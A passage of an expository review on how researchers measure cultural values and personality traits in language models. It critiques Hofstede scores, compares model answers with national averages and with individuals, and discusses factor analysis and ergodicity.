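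The constant cancels when researchers subtract one score from another on the same scale. Masoud and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem in a related way, by comparing a model's ranking of countries with the ranking given by the countries' published scores.

In principle, a researcher could set the constant by surveying people who match Hofstede's original sample in a country with a known score. That would calibrate a new human survey, but the model would still not match the sample. Masoud and colleagues note that respondents should be similar in gender, age group, education and occupation and differ only in nationality. A language model has none of these five characteristics.

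The published scores also change. The Culture Factor Group's *Frequently asked questions* describes both the definitions and the country scores as a process, and a recent revision markedly lowered the individualism score of the United States. Such a revision could make a model less "American" even if all its answers stayed the same.

### From a low score to a prediction about deference

A typical use of these scores is the argument that a model answers like a low-power-distance country, so it will defer less to authority. It would matter if it were true, because people want to know whether an AI system will question a bad order. Written out, the argument needs five premises:

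1. The model's power distance score is low by the standard of countries.
2. The four questions measure a single thing, the acceptance of unequal power.
3. People in low-power-distance countries defer less to authority than people elsewhere.
4. Whatever accompanies low power distance in people also accompanies it in a model.
5. A model acts in line with its questionnaire answers.

The free constant and the lack of a matched sample undermine the claim that the score is low. A researcher can establish only that the model scores lower than another model, or lower than it does under another prompt.

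A model's scores may depend on the question format. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of 15 countries. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, also found that reordering the options changed results on Hofstede's questionnaire, and that models matched cultures more closely when they could answer freely.

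Results for power distance were more stable in another of Khan and colleagues' tests. The models acted as recruiters and rated 100 pairs of cover letters per dimension, with the letters in each pair rewritten to express opposite poles. Requiring the models to give reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77 on long-term orientation but only 0.015 on power distance. The small effect could mean that the models had a stable preference about power distance, or that they had no preference for the instruction to change.

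Gerlach and Eriksson tested the second premise, that the four questions measure one thing. They put the individualism, power distance and indulgence questions to 22,863 people in 57 countries, about four fifths of them students. They then calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how far the questions in a scale vary together, with each country as one case. For four standardised questions whose average correlation is $\bar r$, the formula is:

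$$\alpha=\frac{4\bar r}{1+3\bar r}$$

A common rule of thumb sets the minimum at 0.70, which requires an average correlation of about 0.37. Gerlach and Eriksson repeated the calculation on 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28, because some respondents' circumstances might have obscured the pattern. They also checked whether countries' new scores correlated with the published ones.

| Scale | Alpha, everyone | Alpha, young female students | Correlation with published scores |
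|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.34 | 0.17 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The power distance scale had an alpha of −0.71, which corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.12 between its questions, even after reversing those that count in the opposite direction. So countries that scored high on one question tended, if anything, to score slightly low on the others. The question about two bosses alone correlated at 0.54 with the published scores, much better than the full scale that contains it.

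Hofstede had dismissed a similar finding about an earlier version of the questionnaire. He argued that the scale had to be reliable because its country scores were well established as valid, and suggested that badly matched samples might be to blame. Poor matching is a less plausible explanation here because the alphas were low among young female students, although even that group was not matched on everything. His argument from validity has some support as regards the dimensions themselves. A meta-analysis by Taras and colleagues found that replications, many of which used other questionnaires, matched Hofstede's original country differences fairly closely, though less so over time. Power distance may therefore be a real national dimension that the 2013 questions measure badly. This doesn't help tests of language models, because they typically use the 2013 questions and compare the answers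 with country scores that come mostly from older questions.

Even if the scale worked perfectly, concluding that people in low-scoring countries defer less would still be an ecological inference. That inference can be weak, since Hofstede estimated that nationality accounts for 4.2% of the variance in individuals' answers. If answers follow a normal distribution, and one country is one standard deviation above the average country while another is one below, a random person from the higher country gives a higher answer than a random person from the lower one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An index that combines several questions might separate people better, but only if individuals' answers to those questions are correlated, and Hofstede warned that they usually aren't.

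One of the questions is how often, "in your experience", subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss. The answer describes the respondent's workplace rather than their own values. A person who hates hierarchy but has a domineering boss will truthfully answer "always", which raises their power distance score. These answers are useful as reports about workplaces when averaged over a country. It's much less clear what a model's answer describes, since a model has no boss, though presumably it reflects descriptions of work in its training text.

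The fourth premise extends the inference from people to models. Hofstede thinks people acquire their basic values before about the age of ten, from their family, neighbourhood and school. If that upbringing is what links a Dane's survey answers to their conduct at work, a model lacks that link, because its answers come from training on text and annotators' choices. Training could produce a similar link, but someone would have to show that it does.

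Existing evidence suggests that a model's answers to questions about values are a weak guide to its actions. Didenko and colleagues cite one study that found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between the values researchers elicited from a model and the model's own ratings of corresponding actions. Another study they cite found correlations below 0.3 between stated values and behaviour in a donation task. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes a benchmark by Kharchenko and colleagues that asked models for advice in situations involving five of Hofstede's dimensions. The models could tell opposing values apart, but they didn't apply them consistently in their advice, even when the prompt specified the country of the person asking.

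The conclusion that a model with a low score will resist authority might well be true anyway. One way to test it without relying on any of the five premises is to give the model the same questionable instruction from a chief executive in some conversations and from a trainee in others, and compare how often it complies.

### Whether one dimension predicts the others

Researchers reporting cultural alignment sometimes infer from a match on one or two dimensions that a model matches the culture as a whole. Khan and colleagues tested whether this inference is safe. They divided 65 countries equally among five models and prompted each model to answer Hofstede's questionnaire from the perspective of each of its 13 countries. They sorted the countries into clusters with similar scores, first using all six dimensions and then using every smaller set. If a few dimensions were enough to characterise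 a culture, the clusters from the smaller sets would closely resemble the clusters from all six. They measured the resemblance with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical clusters and around 0 for chance agreement.

Agreement with the full set of six dimensions was close to chance when few dimensions were used and rose above 0.8 when nearly all were. Some agreement is guaranteed for the larger sets, because a set of five dimensions shares five sixths of its data with the full set. The near-chance result for small sets matters more, because it means that a model that resembles Japan on power distance under a Japanese prompt could resemble almost any country on the other dimensions.

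Khan and colleagues ran the same analysis on the human country scores, and it failed there too, so this part of their evidence doesn't show anything peculiar to language models. Hofstede describes the six dimensions as independent, and if they are, one of them shouldn't predict the others. However, indulgence did most to reinforce the human clusters, while uncertainty avoidance did most to reinforce the models' clusters.

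Each model answered for a different set of countries, so some of the differences between the simulated countries may be differences between GPT-4o and Llama. Every answer also came from a country prompt, so the experiment covers how models portray cultures but not how they answer when they aren't asked to portray one. Khan and colleagues themselves caution that their results don't make cultural evaluations fundamentally invalid.

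### Scoring individuals with a country formula

*What national culture dimension scores for individuals tell us about people* reports an attempt to apply national dimensions to individuals, despite the claim that they can't be applied this way. The study covered 44,000 people from 54 countries and used two dimensions from a revised version of Hofstede's model, collectivism versus individualism and monumentalism versus flexibility. The second roughly contrasts a proud, unchanging self with a humble, adaptable one. The researchers used regression on country data to find a formula that turns survey answers into a dimension score, then applied it to each person's answers. When averaged by country, the individual scores correlated with the original country scores at 0.98 for the first dimension and 0.92 for the second.

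These correlations are impressive, but they don't show that the dimensions describe how individuals differ. If the formula is linear, as regression formulas usually are, averaging people's scores gives the same result as applying the formula to the country's average answers. With $x_{ik}$ for person $i$'s answer to question $k$, and a bar for the mean in country $g$:

$$s_i=a+\sum_k b_k x_{ik}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \bar s_g=a+\sum_k b_k\,\bar x_{gk}$$

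The right-hand side contains only country means, so the 0.98 measures how well the formula fits countries. It would be just as high if the questions were unrelated to one another within every country. The researchers acknowledge this, describing their method as "imposing the structure of countries on individuals".

The study still allows researchers to give an individual a position on a national scale, as long as they don't treat that position as a personality trait. It also allows comparisons between groups within a country, such as men and women or ethnic groups. For a language model, this suggests that researchers could apply the same formula to the model's answers and see where the result falls among the 44,000 individual scores, which would be a better comparison than the usual one with the nearest country average.

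It would often be hard to infer nationality from the answer, because the scores of individuals from different countries overlapped heavily. The researchers took this overlap as confirmation that a country's score doesn't transfer to its citizens. They argue that a national culture works as a codebook shared by everyone in the country, whatever their personal values. This might be a useful way to think about models, which could know many such codebooks, but it would describe what a model knows rather than what it values. The study also didn't cover power distance.

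### Comparing models with each other

Another way to keep these measurements useful is to compare models only with each other, not with countries. Didenko and colleagues took this approach and found that the rank order of their twenty models was steadier than the scores.

Didenko and colleagues used a later version of the Inglehart–Welzel axes, running from sacred to secular values and from obedient to emancipative ones. Their 224 two-option scenarios cover every combination of seven topics, four roles and eight narrower values, such as scepticism or autonomy. A model's score is the share of its choices that are secular or emancipative. For each factor, they ranked the models under each condition and then averaged the correlations between the rankings. Each topic and role has its own scenarios, so even perfectly stable models would not reach a correlation of 1 across topics or across roles.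 They therefore also estimated the highest attainable value for these factors.

| What varied | Models | Obedient–emancipative (highest attainable) | Sacred–secular (highest attainable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness of sampling | 11 | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.99 (1.00) |
| English or Russian | 11 | 0.90 (1.00) | 0.79 (1.00) |
| Topic | 20 | 0.59 (0.69) | 0.41 (0.44) |
| Role | 20 | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.35 (0.56) |

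All of these are better than chance, but the order was more stable at the extremes than in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes. T-Lite, a Russian model, ranged from 4th to 19th on the emancipative axis depending on its role. It would therefore be unsafe to claim that one mid-ranked model is more secular than its neighbour.

The role effect is also relevant to deference. Averaged over the models and both axes, the secular or emancipative share was 80% when models judged someone else's behaviour but 57% when they acted as an agent on a user's behalf. An opinion questionnaire resembles the first situation, but people who worry about AI systems following orders are concerned with the second.

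Some of the stability may come from the test's construction. Didenko and colleagues could automatically identify the secular or emancipative option in 141 scenarios, and it was listed second in 129 of them. They kept the order of options fixed in the main experiment, so a model that tended to pick the second option would score high on both axes in every condition. A pilot study found no substantial order effects, but its details are lost. No people took the test, so its results can't support the claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 leans more emancipative than Norwegians, though they can support the claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 leans more emancipative than GPT-5 on these scenarios.

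Asseri and Asseri compared two countries without comparing a model's score with a published one. They tested JEV, a model released by TypeSafe in September 2026 that returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. They had it answer Hofstede's 24 questions as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas, with the same combinations of age and gender in both groups, and subtracted the American scores from the Saudi scores. The subtraction removes the constant. The design also follows the rule about matched samples in form, although the samples are descriptions of people rather than real people. The table shows the results in English next to the differences between the two countries' published scores.

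| Saudi minus American score | JEV's personas | Published country scores |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +36.8 | +55 |
| Individualism | −73.6 | −66 |
| Masculinity | +9.6 | −2 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +15.5 | +34 |
| Long-term orientation | −33.0 | +10 |
| Indulgence | −43.2 | −16 |

The six published differences can be treated as a vector in six-dimensional space. JEV's vector extended 87% as far in that direction, but its endpoint was still 62% of the published vector's length from the published endpoint, mostly because its difference in long-term orientation had the opposite sign. JEV's Saudi personas expressed more national pride and attached more importance to doing a friend a service, and the formula counts both as short-term orientation. In Arabic, JEV's vector extended only 62% as far in the published direction. The overall direction was the same in all eight phrasings of the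 request that Asseri and Asseri tried, so it is a reasonably reliable finding about how this model portrays Saudis and Americans.

They also asked the questions without any persona. JEV's answers were then closer to those of its American personas than to those of its Saudi ones in 15 of 16 combinations of language and phrasing. Results like this lead people to call a model culturally American. In English, however, the default profile was 61.5 points from the average American persona, and nearly all of that distance was in directions unrelated to the difference between the two nationalities.

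## Agreement with a country's average and agreement with its people

A claim that a model is culturally aligned with a country can mean that its answers are close to the country's average answers or to those of individual people who live there. Researchers mostly measure closeness to a single national answer, but readers can easily take the claim to be about people. For example, Kabir and colleagues scored models on ten questions from the World Values Survey, with one reference answer per question for each country. When they prompted GPT-4o in English, with the usual answer options, to answer as a middle-class, educated Bangladeshi man under 50, it matched the reference answer for Bangladesh on eight of the ten questions. This doesn't show that GPT-4o agreed with 80% of Bangladeshis, or that any Bangladeshi would have agreed with it on eight questions.

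A short derivation connects the two claims. Suppose a model answers $m$ and $N$ people answer $x_1$ to $x_N$, with mean $\bar x$. The gap between the model and one person is the gap between the model and the mean plus the gap between the mean and that person, or $m-x_i=(m-\bar x)+(\bar x-x_i)$. Square this and average over everyone. The mixed term cancels, as it did in the covariance formula, leaving:

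$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (m-x_i)^2=(m-\bar x)^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2$$

The average squared distance from the model's answer to each person's answer equals the squared distance from the model's answer to the country's mean, plus the variance among the people's answers. The model's answer affects only the distance to the mean.

If half the people in a country answer 1 on a five-point question and half answer 5, the mean is 3 and the variance is 4.

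| Model's answer | Distance to the mean | Average squared distance to people | Average absolute distance to people | People who gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0% |

An answer of 3 equals the mean, although no respondent gave that answer. It still has the lowest average squared distance from the respondents' answers, because squaring gives large differences more weight and 3 is at most two steps from any of them.

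With absolute distances, the best answer is the median instead of the mean. In the evenly split country, every value from 1 to 5 is a median, so all answers tie. If 60% of people answered 1 and 40% answered 5, the mean would be 2.6, but the best answer would be 1. Its average distance from people's answers would be 1.6, compared with 2 for an answer of 3.

When researchers compare several models on one country, the variance in people's answers is the same for every model, so squared distance to the mean and average squared distance to the people rank the models the same way. The two measures can give different rankings when researchers compare one model across countries, because the variance can differ. A model that answers 3 is closer to the average of the split country than to the average of a country where everybody answers 4, but its average squared distance to people is 4 in the split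 country and 1 in the unanimous one.

### Matching the spread of opinion

Another option is to compare the whole distribution of answers. A model that answered 1 half the time and 5 half the time would match the split country's distribution exactly. But its average squared distance from a randomly chosen person would be 8, twice that of a model that always answers 3. Reproducing a population's disagreements is therefore a different goal from staying close to its members.

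In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used US opinion polls to compare the distribution of models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups. They measured the distance between two distributions by how much of one would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to match the other. By this measure, each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. Prompting a model to answer like a particular group did not remove the mismatch.

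A single American who answered consistently would probably score badly on this measure too. For such a person, the measure is the average absolute distance between their answer and everyone else's, whereas a group can score well because its members disagree. Santurkar and colleagues also found that some models put nearly all their probability on the most common opinion. If 60% of people choose one of two options, a model that always picks it agrees with a random person 60% of the time. A model that reproduces the 60–40 split gets a perfect score but agrees with a random person only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

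Comparing distributions makes more sense when the claim is about a population. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested six models built for India and six general ones. It placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map and compared their answers with national answer distributions on 94 questions that divide Indians from Americans. The Indian models were no closer to India than the general ones, and an average American respondent was a better proxy for Indian values than any of them. This is good evidence against marketing claims that the Indian models reflect India, but it doesn't show how many individual Indians would disagree with them.

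### Ten models and 50,116 people

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, measured agreement with people directly. Their data came from the European Social Survey's 2023–24 wave, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They put the survey's questions on values and opinions to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, asking each question 20 times in English and keeping each model's most common answer. They left out eight questions that at least one model refused every time. The alignment of person $p$ with model $m$ on question $q$ is:

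$$A_{p,m,q}=1-\frac{|a_{p,q}-a_{m,q}|}{R_q}$$

Here $a$ stands for an answer and $R_q$ for the number of answer options. Answers one step apart on a five-point question score 0.8. An appendix describes $R_q$ as the scale's range, which would make that score 0.75. Wightman and colleagues averaged the scores over questions for each person, and then over people for each country or demographic group.

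The models' overall averages ranged from 0.581 to 0.745. Wightman and colleagues put little weight on any single score because these averages shifted when they redrew each model's answers at random from its 20 attempts. The differences between groups of people stayed much the same. The models agreed more with people who were richer, better educated and less religious. The widest gap within any demographic variable was 0.051, between Protestants (highest) and Muslims (lowest). The gap between the highest country, Sweden, and the lowest, Bulgaria, was larger, at 0.090.

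Sweden might score higher only because it has more of the kinds of people the models agree with. To check, Wightman and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict a respondent's country from 15 demographic variables, including education, income, occupation and religion. They then divided each respondent's survey weight by the probability the algorithm assigned to that person's actual country. A Bulgarian assigned a 2% probability of being from Bulgaria therefore counted five times as much as one assigned 10%. This made each country's sample resemble the pooled European one.

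If demographic make-up explained the differences between countries, reweighting should have brought their averages closer together, but it barely did. The standard deviation of the averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.0249 to 0.0241 for GPT-5.5, and the largest drop for any model was 0.0025. The reweighting was imperfect, especially for religious denomination, and it couldn't adjust for anything the survey didn't record. The result is still fairly strong evidence that a Swede and a Bulgarian with similar demographics differ in how much they agree with these models.

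Wightman and colleagues also tested how well they could predict each person's alignment score. Country alone explained from 7.3% of the variance (Mistral Large) to 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6), at least as much as all 15 demographic variables together. Country and demographics combined explained from 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) to 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7). So even for the most predictable model, more than half of the variance in people's scores remained unexplained.

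These percentages measure people's agreement with a model, not their values. A person whose answer is two steps above the model's gets the same score as a person whose answer is two steps below it, so two countries could disagree sharply and still have equal average scores.

The results also depended heavily on the choice of questions. Twenty-one of the survey's questions come from Schwartz's value questionnaire, which asks respondents how similar they are to a described person, such as someone who wants to be rich. On these questions, country explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, both in absolute terms and relative to demographics. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, for which country still explained much more than demographics. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader set, which includes questions on climate policy and gay couples' right to adopt, may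 reflect a country's politics and media. They don't consider either set the correct one, because people with the same abstract values can want opposite laws.

### Models that answer in the middle

A model can score well on this measure by avoiding strong answers. If a population's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, an answer of 3 is on average 1.2 steps from a person's answer, while an answer of 1 is on average 2 steps away. A model that answers 3 would therefore seem better aligned than one that answers 1, even if it had no view.

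Wightman and colleagues identify Mistral Large as a model that favours middle answers, along with Claude Opus 4.7 in their main text and Claude Opus 4.6 in an appendix. These three also have the highest overall alignment scores of the ten models. This may be a coincidence, but it makes it hard to interpret the ranking as one of shared values.

To test whether caution could also explain the differences between groups, Wightman and colleagues scored a hypothetical model that always chooses the exact centre of the scale. This model has no opinions, so it can agree more with one group than another only because some groups give less extreme answers. Its scores did differ between groups, but not in the same pattern as the real models' scores. Wightman and colleagues conclude that extreme answering doesn't account for their main findings, though it may contribute for some groups. The test works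 for comparing groups of people, but it doesn't show how much of Claude Opus 4.7's 0.745 comes from agreement and how much from staying near the middle.

### The dispute over nations as units

Psychologists debated how much a nation's average reveals about its people long before researchers compared those averages with chatbots. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined three surveys, covering about 42,000 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,000 people in 19 European countries and 85,000 people in 62 countries. On average, country accounted for a little over a tenth of the variance in self-reported values. People in most places rated autonomy, relationships and competence as highly important, and only conformity values seemed to be shared within a culture and to differ between cultures. Fischer and Schwartz took this to refute strong claims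 that culture determines values.

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On "Nationology"*, reply that culture is collective by definition, so variation among individuals is the wrong thing to look at. They compare a nation to a gravitational field that draws individuals towards a central tendency. Averaging removes random and arbitrary individual variation and leaves the tendency visible, which they call the "miracle of aggregation". When they averaged World Values Survey answers by town or region, nations accounted for most of the remaining variation, and ethnic, linguistic, religious and demographic groupings added almost nothing.

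Country accounts for more of the variance among group averages than among individuals, partly because of arithmetic. Suppose country accounts for 10% of the variance among individuals, and we average random groups of 100 people from the same country. Out of an original total of 100, the within-country variance shrinks from 90 to 0.9 while the between-country variance stays at 10, so country now accounts for 10/10.9, or 92%, even though the people haven't changed. However, towns aren't random groups. If towns in the same country had very different values, averaging by town would preserve those differences, so Akaliyski and colleagues' result is still evidence that nations differ more than the places inside them.

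Both sides can therefore be right at their own level of analysis. Akaliyski and colleagues have a good case for using nations to study collective culture, but the variation they average away is what matters to anyone dealing with a single person. Wightman and colleagues' results support each side in part. Country differences survived the reweighting, as Akaliyski and colleagues would expect, but demographic variables also mattered a good deal at the individual level. For Claude Opus 4.7, country explained at most 22% of the variance, and adding demographics raised this to 42.8%.

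### Advice fitted to a nationality

The dispute matters in practice when a chatbot learns a user's nationality and adjusts its advice to suit the average person in that country. If values follow a normal distribution, country accounts for 10% of the variance, and the user's country is one standard deviation of country averages more collectivist than the average country, about 37% of its people are still less collectivist than the overall average. Making the advice more collectivist would adjust it in the wrong direction for them.

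Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, tested whether models adjust their advice like this. They wrote 50 dilemmas for each of five Hofstede dimensions, partly with GPT-3.5. In one, a medicine would protect the user's immunocompromised family but make the user very ill. Taking it counts as the collectivist choice and refusing it as the individualist one. They gave the dilemmas to five models for each of 36 countries, either naming the country in an English prompt or translating the dilemma into a language closely tied to the country. For each dimension, they correlated the countries' published scores with the share of answers on the matching side of the dimension. The table shows the results for prompts that named the country. "Achievement" is a newer name for Hofstede's masculinity dimension.

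| Model | Individualism | Achievement | Uncertainty avoidance | Long-term orientation | Power distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.39 | −0.03 | −0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Command R+ | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.24 |

The models followed national scores weakly on individualism and hardly at all on long-term orientation, where more than 80% of answers favoured the long term. On power distance, four of the five tended to answer in the opposite direction to the country's score. Results also depended on how the prompt indicated the country. GPT-4's correlation for uncertainty avoidance was 0.39 when the prompt named the country and −0.35 when only the language suggested it. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), a study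 of interpersonal advice, also distinguishes nationality personas from native-language prompts.

Kharchenko and colleagues describe the prompt as stating the user's nationality, but it tells the model to imagine being "proudly and thoroughly" from the country. This wording encourages models to perform a nationality, and some did. Command R+, playing a Russian, advised giving up American social media and drinking vodka with friends instead. Llama 3 used the word "comrade" in most of its Russian answers and invented an Armenian proverb. These models are old now, and a user who merely mentioned being Russian might not have received such replies even then.

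Kharchenko and colleagues count a model's failure to vary its advice by country as a lack of cultural alignment. They argue that advice that conflicts with a society's values can have lasting consequences, such as the disapproval of the user's community. This is a good reason to use national averages to tell users how the people around them might react, but a much weaker reason to assume that the user shares the majority's view. Kharchenko and colleagues acknowledge that scoring countries can stereotype the people in them, and recommend that a model state its cultural reasoning openly so that the user can reject it. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), which describes how to adjust a model's internal activity by country, also acknowledges the problem of flattening the diversity within countries.

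*From Anger to Joy* (2025) reports later experiments in which four models, given 110 nationality personas, overgeneralised cultural norms when attributing emotions to people. By contrast, in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), researchers named a society and asked models to predict its members' average ratings of how appropriate various behaviours were. Every model underestimated the variation between societies under each of three phrasings, and accuracy was far lower across societies than within them. A model prompted with a nationality can therefore misrepresent the country's average as well as its individual members.

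*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compares models' ratings with those of individual American and Chinese participants, which is more suitable for claims about people. On a questionnaire about morality, a model that adopted a participant's nationality or language moved towards that participant's answers more readily if it came from the participant's country.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, studied what individuals lose when a model adapts to their group. They had seven models answer 55 World Values Survey questions on behalf of each of 1,000 respondents. The models received no information about the person, a demographic profile, or an invented conversation about careers or investments based on that profile. The profiles gave age, education, occupation, social class, immigration status and continent, but not nationality. Zhong and colleagues correlated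 the model's answers with the person's own. They also counted how often the model's answers were closer than the person's own to the typical answers of that person's demographic group. They put the human baseline for this measure at 50%.

| Model | Correlation, no information | Correlation, profile | Correlation, conversation | Closer to the group, profile | Closer to the group, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
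| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Profiles improved the correlation for five of the seven models, but they also pulled most models' answers towards the group. Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but a good guesser with so little information would do the same. By the decomposition above, someone who knows only a person's group minimises the expected squared error by guessing the group's mean, and cannot tell apart two people with identical profiles. Measured against the 50% baseline, this ideal guesser would appear to stereotype the most. The explanation fits Qwen2.5 7B less well, because the profile moved its answers towards the group and made them less accurate.

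Conversations reduced the pull towards the group for all seven models. Zhong and colleagues found a similar effect for three of four models with 80 real conversations, and suggest that AI assistants should remember a user's past interactions instead of demographic labels. But answers that were less typical of the group didn't always match the individual better. With conversations, GPT-5.1's answers were much less typical of the group, yet they matched individuals less well than when it had no information about them. Qwen2.5 7B, also with no information, reached a correlation of 0.599, only 0.018 below the highest that any model reached with a profile.

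## Traits and abilities defined by differences between people

Unlike power distance, which comes from comparing countries, personality traits and general intelligence come from comparing people. A dimension on which people differ still need not describe how any one of them works. The same problem arises when evaluators give a personality or ability test to one language model.

Psychologists find these dimensions with factor analysis. Suppose people who say they enjoy parties also tend to say they talk to strangers. The analyst proposes an unobserved variable, called a factor, to account for the correlation, and might name it extraversion. In the simplest version, person $i$'s expected answer to question $j$, measured from the average answer, is:

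$$E(X_{ij})=\lambda_j\,\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the person's position on the factor and $\lambda_j$, the loading, is how strongly the question reflects it. With standardised answers, two questions that share only this factor correlate at the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56. The method uses only these correlations. A question that everybody answers the same way correlates with nothing, so it can't contribute to a factor, however important its subject.

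Personality questionnaires usually yield the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Scores on different ability tests tend to correlate positively, and factor analysis of these scores yields a general factor called *g*.

### Einstein and the fruit fly

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that a factor model can support the claim that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their test scores, but not the claim that Einstein solved a test question because of his great intelligence. The model does not describe what happens inside Einstein.

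Part of their argument is that a probability can describe either one person or a group. Suppose a statistical model gives people at John's level a 70% chance of answering "2 + 2" correctly. John might be right 70% of the time, or 70% of people at his level might always be right and the other 30% never. Data from one sitting fit both interpretations equally well. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to ask John the same question many times and wipe his memory after each attempt. This is impossible with people but easy with a language model, since every new conversation starts without any memory of the last. Studies that give a language model a questionnaire only once don't make use of this advantage.

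A cause also has to vary with its effect, but a standard factor model treats a person's position as constant. We could instead make the counterfactual claim that Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent, but we would have to specify what "less intelligent" means. If it means having John's intelligence, or a fruit fly's, the claim is only a comparison between Einstein and John, or between people and flies. Borsboom and colleagues call it a fallacy of division to infer a cause within Einstein from such a comparison. Height is different because we know how to change it in one person. For example, platform shoes would let Einstein reach the same shelf as a taller man.

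They also imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. None of these steps is "intelligence". Two people with the same score might fail the same question for different reasons, one because he forgets the patterns and the other because he can't rotate shapes in his head.

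A model can fit data across people well without describing the structure within each person. The psychologist Peter Molenaar and colleagues simulated people with different internal structures, so that one person's answers over time followed one factor, another's two, and so on. A model with one or two factors still fitted the data across people very well, even when most individuals had some other structure.

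Borsboom and colleagues call a construct locally homogeneous if the same structure describes differences between people and changes within each person, as may be the case for mood or arousal. A locally heterogeneous construct has a clear structure across people but different structures within different people. A trait that hardly changes within anybody is locally irrelevant, because it can explain only why people differ. Borsboom and colleagues find it "slightly embarrassing" that psychologists can't say which description fits most of their constructs.

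The philosopher Weinberger objected in 2015 that a cause in a population must be a cause in some part of it, and ultimately in at least one person. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that a position on *g* isn't a fact about one person. If the scale has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, "John's score is 1" means only that 84% of people score lower. John's score would fall to 0 if something impaired his thinking, but also if everyone else improved by one standard deviation. If everyone else died, his score would become meaningless, but his count of 40 correct answers would not change. Borsboom doesn't much like this conclusion, because searches for "genes for intelligence" make little sense under it, but he thinks the model permits it.

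A language model's raw score is likewise its own, while "more extraverted than 84% of people" is a position in a particular sample.

### Ergodicity and the typists

Molenaar's *A manifesto on Psychology as idiographic science* (2004) explicitly stated the condition for moving between the two levels, using a concept from thermodynamics called ergodicity. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, divide it into two requirements. The process must be stationary, meaning that each person's averages, variances and correlations stay the same over time, and homogeneous, meaning that these are the same for everyone. If both hold, measuring a hundred people once gives the same statistics as measuring one person a hundred times. This condition is very demanding. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* points out that if smoking were ergodic and 20% of a population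 smoked, every member would be a smoker for 20% of their life.

Typing isn't ergodic either, since faster typists make fewer errors but hurrying makes any one typist less accurate. An invented formula separates the effect of skill from the effect of hurrying:

$$\text{errors per page}=20-0.3\times\text{skill}+0.1\times\text{speed}$$

In this example, a typist's skill is their comfortable speed in words per minute. Someone comfortable at 40 makes 12 errors at that speed, and someone comfortable at 80 makes 4. Across typists, each extra word per minute is associated with 0.2 fewer errors. A manager who knew only this might tell the slower typist to speed up to 50, expecting 10 errors. The typist would make 13, because their speed has changed but not their skill. Hurrying affects both typists identically, so differences in skill alone are enough to break homogeneity.

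Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, looked for discrepancies between group and individual results in six samples of people measured repeatedly. Individuals showed two to four times as much variance around the expected value as groups did. *Person, Population, Mechanism* highlights their results on fear and avoidance. The two were always positively correlated across people, but they were uncorrelated within some individuals, and a few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

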